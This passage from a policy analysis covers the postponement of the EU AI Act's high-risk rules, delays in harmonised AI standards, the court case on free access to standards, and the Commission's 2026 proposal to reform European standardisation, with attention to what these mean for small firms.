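The European Commission's proposed amendment linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, much as the Alliance had asked. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), dates the proposal to 19 November 2025. That was four weeks after the Alliance's report, too soon for the report to have been a major cause. Pinsent Masons had already reported in the summer that the Commission's decision would depend on whether the standards were ready. In September the Danish presidency of the Council asked member states whether the delay justified a pause, and Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* describes them as split.

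Other groups for smaller companies sided with the Alliance. SMEunited, a federation of small-business associations, praised the proposal in EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus EAIF Statement* called the extension a response to a long-standing demand by start-ups.

Parliament and the Council kept the postponement but dropped the link to the standards. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old start date. The rules now apply to stand-alone high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months for most products.

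In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council agree with the Alliance that delays to standards, guidance and national authorities threatened to raise costs so much that the old date was no longer justified. But the new dates apply to firms of every size. For small firms, the law instead simplifies some of the obligations. They may use a simplified form for technical documentation, and a simplified way to meet the quality management requirements, once reserved for microenterprises, is now open to all SMEs. EU law defines a microenterprise as having fewer than ten staff, so the CV firm, which has ten, would not previously have qualified.

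### Two dates through the formula

If the Commission cites the last relevant standard on 2 December 2026, the letter's six-month period would end on 2 June 2027. Under the letter's proposal, however, the CV firm's obligations could not begin before August 2027, so they would begin then, four months earlier than under the law. If the Commission cites the last standard on 2 September 2027, the obligations would begin on 2 March 2028 under the proposal. Under the law, they would still begin on 2 December 2027, which leaves the firm three months to apply the standard.

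The letter's condition also includes sandboxes, which the amended Act gives member states until 2 August 2027 to open. If any country takes until then, the high-risk rules could not apply before 2 February 2028 under the letter's proposal, even if the standards are ready earlier.

| Last standard cited | Letter, counting standards only | Letter, if the last sandbox opens on 2 August 2027 | Law, for recruitment software |
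|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | August 2027 | 2 February 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| 2 September 2027 | 2 March 2028 | 2 March 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

Guidance could push the date back further. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring products after sale, and its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). For AI in regulated products, the law's date of August 2028 is later than the letter's date in every case shown here.

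The fixed dates let a firm plan, but they leave it with the risk that the standards are late again. Under the preamble, the Commission is to have the support measures ready "in due time", but there is no consequence if it fails. The last citation must come by 2 June 2027 for the CV firm to get the six months that the Alliance wanted. To get the 12 months that Kilian's interviewees considered normal, the firm needed all the standards by 2 December 2026, but it had only one by then.

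### Faster drafting and who takes part

EN 18286 is still the only standard known to have been cited for the Act. A 2026 information sheet on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. If the Alliance counted in the same way, the published share has stayed at about a third since October 2025, because the programme has grown along with the number of published standards. The next core standard may be the one on cybersecurity. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry *prEN 18282* gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. If the Commission again takes about three months to cite the standard, the citation would come in April, nearly eight months before the high-risk rules apply.

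CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the key standards available by the end of 2026. To meet that date, they took several measures in October 2025, including allowing JTC 21 to skip the final vote. If JTC 21 does so, CEN-CENELEC will deal with comments from the public enquiry only in the next version of the standard. That is too late for a small firm outside the standards bodies to change the first version it has to apply.

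CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry remains open to everybody. According to the law firm CMS, critics think that having a small group draft the most delayed texts weakens consensus, and some of JTC 21's own drafters expected serious harm to standardisation. The group clearly narrowed access to the drafting, but no public figures compare participation before and after the change, so the number of people who lost influence is unknown.

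The shortcut does not seem to have affected EN 18286. iTeh Standards records a formal approval vote on it that closed on 11 June 2026, about seven weeks earlier than forecast in early 2025. The other drafts may be treated differently, and CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* makes direct publication after the enquiry the default for European standards in general.

This puts the Alliance's first two campaigns in conflict. Small firms need the standards early enough to apply them, but they need time to comment on them, and they have fewer people to do either. The postponement could have eased the conflict by giving JTC 21 another 16 months. So far, there is no public sign that CEN and CENELEC have used the extra time to reopen the drafting group.

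## The campaign for free access and the 2026 reform proposal

Even after the Commission has cited a standard, small firms normally have to buy the text from a national standards body. Free access is the third demand linked to the Alliance, but the explicit call for free AI standards came from SBS. The Court of Justice settled much of the principle in March 2024, in a case that two transparency groups had brought. In October 2026 the Commission proposed to write free access into a new law on standardisation, but by then SBS was more worried about who would pay for free access.

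### Affordable or free

The Alliance complained about the price of standards before the AI Act existed. In January 2020 it published a position paper on cybersecurity standards that listed four obstacles for small firms, starting with price, followed by standards that do not suit them, low awareness of standards, and poor access to the bodies that write them. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Cyber attacks take out European SMEs every day* (2020), a summary of the paper, says most SMEs "simply can't afford paid-for standards". In that summary, the Alliance asked for affordable standards, not free ones. Small Business Standards (SBS) made much the same request in *EU Cybersecurity Act and the role of standards for SMEs*, which has the same title as the Alliance's position paper.

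Those standards were meant to support voluntary certificates, so a firm that found them too expensive could do without them. The AI Act made the price more important, and Small Business Standards (SBS) went further. In August 2021 it wrote in its *SBS reply to the Artificial Intelligence Act consultation* (2021) that the standards needed to comply with the Act "should be available free of charge". It repeated the demand that September in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

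The August paper credits the Alliance with input to its detailed comments, but the demand for free standards appears only in the opening list of main points. The detailed comments repeat the neighbouring complaint about "one-size-fits-all" standards almost word for word but do not mention price. It is therefore unclear whether the Alliance wrote the demand or merely accepted it.

In its own statements on AI, the Alliance focused on costs other than the price of standards. In the summary of its 2021 paper, it asked for low compliance costs or financial help with assessments. Its comments on the draft standardisation request dealt with the cost of conformity tests, and none of the seven demands in its open letter concerned the price of standards. In the AI chapter of its *Manifesto 2030* (2024), the Alliance warns of "enormous compliance costs" but recommends public support for small, specialised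 AI models. These statements suggest that the campaign for free AI standards was mainly SBS's, with the Alliance supporting it as a founding member and contributor.

### Why standards cost money

Developing standards requires money for secretariats, editing, translation and public consultations, as well as the experts' time. CEN and CENELEC leave sales to their national members, each of which publishes European standards as national ones and sells them under copyright. Some national bodies get much of their income from these sales, while others rely more on membership fees or public money.

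Some European standards also reproduce texts from ISO or IEC, which hold the copyright and license the texts to European and national bodies. If anyone could read the European version for free, fewer people would buy the same text elsewhere in the world. This matters for AI because JTC 21 draws heavily on ISO and IEC texts.

Buying the standards would add little to a single firm's compliance costs. Prices differ between national bodies, but €200 per standard is a reasonable assumption. At that price, the CV-screening firm would pay €1,000 for the five foundational standards, or €7,000 for all 35 or so that serve the Commission's request. Kilian and colleagues estimate that compliance costs €200,000 a year or more, so the five standards would add 0.5% to the first year's costs and the full set 3.5%.

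In 2021 the Commission estimated that a conformity assessment would cost €5,000 to €7,000. Small Business Standards (SBS) called this unrealistic because it covered only the audit and left out consultants and staff time, which would cost several times as much. The full set of standards would cost about as much as the audit, which SBS considered a small part of the total. By SBS's own reasoning, cheaper assessments would have done far more than free standards to reduce what small firms spend on complying with the AI Act.

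The price still causes problems that a percentage doesn't show. A firm has to buy a standard before it can find out whether the standard is useful. One standard may refer to others for its definitions or test methods, and a licence may cover only one reader. Firms also have to pay for new editions, and the first AI standards may need revising early. People outside the industry, such as a rejected job applicant, a trade union or a journalist, may want to know what the CV software was supposed to do, but they cannot recover the price from customers.

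National bodies could lower the cost of access without making all standards free. Small Business Standards' *SBS Position Paper on the Evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012 on European standardisation* (2024) recommends discounted packages for SME associations and more places to consult standards in person. Free drafts are more useful than free final texts to firms that want to influence a standard. Regulation 1025/2012 already lists free access to drafts among the measures that national bodies may take, but only 54% of them provide it.

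### The Public.Resource.Org judgment

The argument that won free access did not concern small firms' budgets. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, a US non-profit run by Carl Malamud, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the copyright holders' commercial interests. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld the refusal in 2021.

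On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. It started from its earlier finding in *James Elliott* that harmonised standards form part of EU law. People must be able to find out what the law requires, and when the detail is in a standard, they need to read the standard to do so. The Court concluded that an overriding public interest in disclosure outweighed the harm to commercial interests.

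The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect a text that forms part of the law. The applicants had also argued that it cannot, but the public interest was enough to decide the case. The Court did not say who should make up for lost sales, or whether the Commission must publish standards that nobody has requested. Small Business Standards overstates the decision when it summarises the judgment as holding that harmonised standards are protected by copyright but must be disclosed.

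Officials have also sometimes described the judgment too broadly. It covers only harmonised standards, and most European standards are not harmonised. Yet Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, told a hearing in March 2026 that under the Court's case law standards should be "public, free, and accessible", according to highlights from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026), an EU advisory body.

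The case was about the EU's law on access to documents, which offers a way to get a standard for free. Anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for a document, and the Commission has 15 working days to reply, or 30 in exceptional cases. Under the Court's reasoning, the CV firm should be able to obtain EN 18286 this way now that the Commission has cited it. But copyright still limits reproduction, so the firm might hesitate to paste clauses into its own procedures or pass the file to a consultant. Many firms would probably rather pay €200 than make a formal request and wait.

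ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the General Court in late 2024 over its decision to release standards that contain their texts. They could also refuse to license their texts for harmonised standards, which might do more harm than a lawsuit. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an analysis for the open-technology group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) lists the effect on the use of international standards among the reasons for reforming the law. Without ISO and IEC texts, JTC 21 would have to write more standards from scratch, and small exporters could face different standards in Europe and elsewhere. EN 18286 is less exposed to this risk than most standards because JTC 21 wrote it for the Act.

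### Who would pay

The standards organisations no longer reject free access outright. In May 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) accepted "free readability" but insisted on copyright. Readability presumably means people could view a text online but not copy or share it. That would be enough for a job applicant checking a rule but less convenient for an engineer who works with the text every day, so national bodies could still sell usable copies. DIGITALEUROPE, a digital industry association, calls for fair compensation for the copyright holders in *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025).

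Small Business Standards (SBS) had asked for free standards in 2021 without explaining how to fund them. After the judgment, it became more cautious. In its 2024 paper, it warned that the loss of sales must not make other standards more expensive for small firms or raise the cost of taking part in technical committees. Its next submission, *SBS reply to the Call for Evidence* (2025), did not mention free access.

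The worry is reasonable, because a national body that loses sales may raise its membership fees. A small firm that wants to help draft standards would then pay more to take part, though it would save a few hundred euros on the finished texts. Free access could therefore undo part of what the Alliance gained in its campaign for a place in the drafting committee.

SBS also has a financial interest of its own, because the EU's Single Market Programme finances SBS and also supports the European standards organisations. Any compensation for lost sales could come out of the same budget. An earlier funding gap arose in 2021, when the contract for the consultants who check harmonised standards ran out. According to SBS's 2024 paper, the resulting backlog of citations had still not cleared three years later.

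Free access for small firms alone would not be enough to comply with the judgment, because the Court based it on the public's right to know the law, which does not depend on the size of the reader's company. It would cost much less than free access for everyone, since multinationals would go on paying, and a lobby for small firms might well have preferred it.

### Light amendments or a new law

Before the Commission published its proposal, neither the Alliance nor SBS had asked for a complete overhaul of Regulation 1025/2012. The Alliance called for "light-targeted amendments" in its 2024 reply to a Commission consultation. *A European Standardisation System suited for new technology trends and SME needs*, its summary of that reply, asked for more balanced participation and for wording on how to finance it in key technologies. It also proposed a new article on getting firms to use standards,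 with an index to track progress, and a stronger role for IT specifications in public procurement. The consultation opened two months after the Court's judgment, but the summary mentions neither the judgment nor the price of standards.

That October, Small Business Standards (SBS) argued that the Regulation was "still fit for purpose" and needed no amendment, only proper implementation. Its position differed little from the Alliance's, since both mainly wanted national bodies to do more for small firms under the existing Articles 5 and 6. Nine months later, when the Commission was preparing a revision, SBS changed its position and asked the Commission to expand the list of measures in Article 6 and make them mandatory. It said the voluntary list had left small firms with conditions that varied from country to country.

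DIHK (2025), the association of German chambers of commerce, listed the judgment, along with faster technology cycles and geopolitics, as a source of pressure to adapt the rules. DIGITALEUROPE told the EU not to "redesign what already works".

### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026, the Commission published its proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that dedicated repositories would give businesses, public authorities and citizens free access to standards developed under EU law, with no need to file a request. European and national standards organisations would have stronger obligations to ensure that SMEs, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part effectively. The proposal would also introduce new rules on transparency and accountability.

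Other measures are meant to save time. The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, let other organisations contribute technical work in urgent or specialised fields, and allow interim texts to support conformity before a full standard is ready. It expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (Bonini, 2026) puts the expected savings at €300 million a year.

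The four-year target would not have helped with AI, because EN 18286 took less than four years and still came too late for the original start date of the high-risk rules. Interim texts look more useful. If JTC 21 could have issued a provisional text on data and bias, and the Commission had recognised it, the CV firm would have had something to work from in 2026. SBS had suggested something similar in 2025, when it asked the Commission to let technical specifications, which are quicker to develop than full standards, give a presumption of conformity in some cases.

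The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may use common specifications, which it describes as a targeted fallback. A little-noticed advantage for small firms is that the Commission adopts these specifications as legal acts, so anyone can read them for free in the Official Journal. SBS nevertheless wants them only as a last resort, because the procedure for adopting them does not guarantee small firms' representatives a part in the drafting. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), would also keep them for well-defined exceptional cases. But with the AI standards this late, a small firm might reasonably prefer specifications it had no part in drafting to going without.

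### Reactions from small-business groups

SBS, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation responded within two days in a joint press statement (EUbusiness, *New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026). They welcomed the aim of a faster and more digital system and noted that the framework for including small firms was "broadly upheld". SMEunited's president, Davide Galli, liked the idea of citing technical specifications.

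The three groups complained mainly that the proposal seemed to limit the role of organisations such as SBS to standards that the Commission has requested in support of EU law. Most of SBS's work in JTC 21 would probably still qualify, but its work in ISO and IEC committees, where many of the AI standards begin, might not. The groups conceded that the proposal does not fully explain how this part would work.

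They also warned that free access would cost money, which must not come from the funding that supports small firms' experts. Five years after calling for free AI standards, SBS was treating them as a possible threat to its budget. The two positions can be reconciled, since one can want both free texts and paid experts. But if the EU will fund only one of them, the experts are probably worth more to small firms, because the texts cost so little.

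The builders' groups were also uneasy about letting more organisations develop standards, because small firms would have more committees to follow. Software companies may see this differently. Adach welcomes the proposal partly because it would benefit open-source communities, and the Alliance has said that many small AI firms build on openly available tools. Its members could therefore gain from the change.

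On 3 December 2026 the three groups followed up with a longer text, Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which supports the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation of SMEs. The Alliance signed neither statement and does not seem to have published its own reaction. It may have left the matter to SBS, as it largely did with free access in 2021.

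Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, which often takes well over a year for EU laws of this kind. Unless the repositories open before the high-risk rules start to apply, the CV firm will have to buy its first AI standards or ask the Commission for them one at a time.
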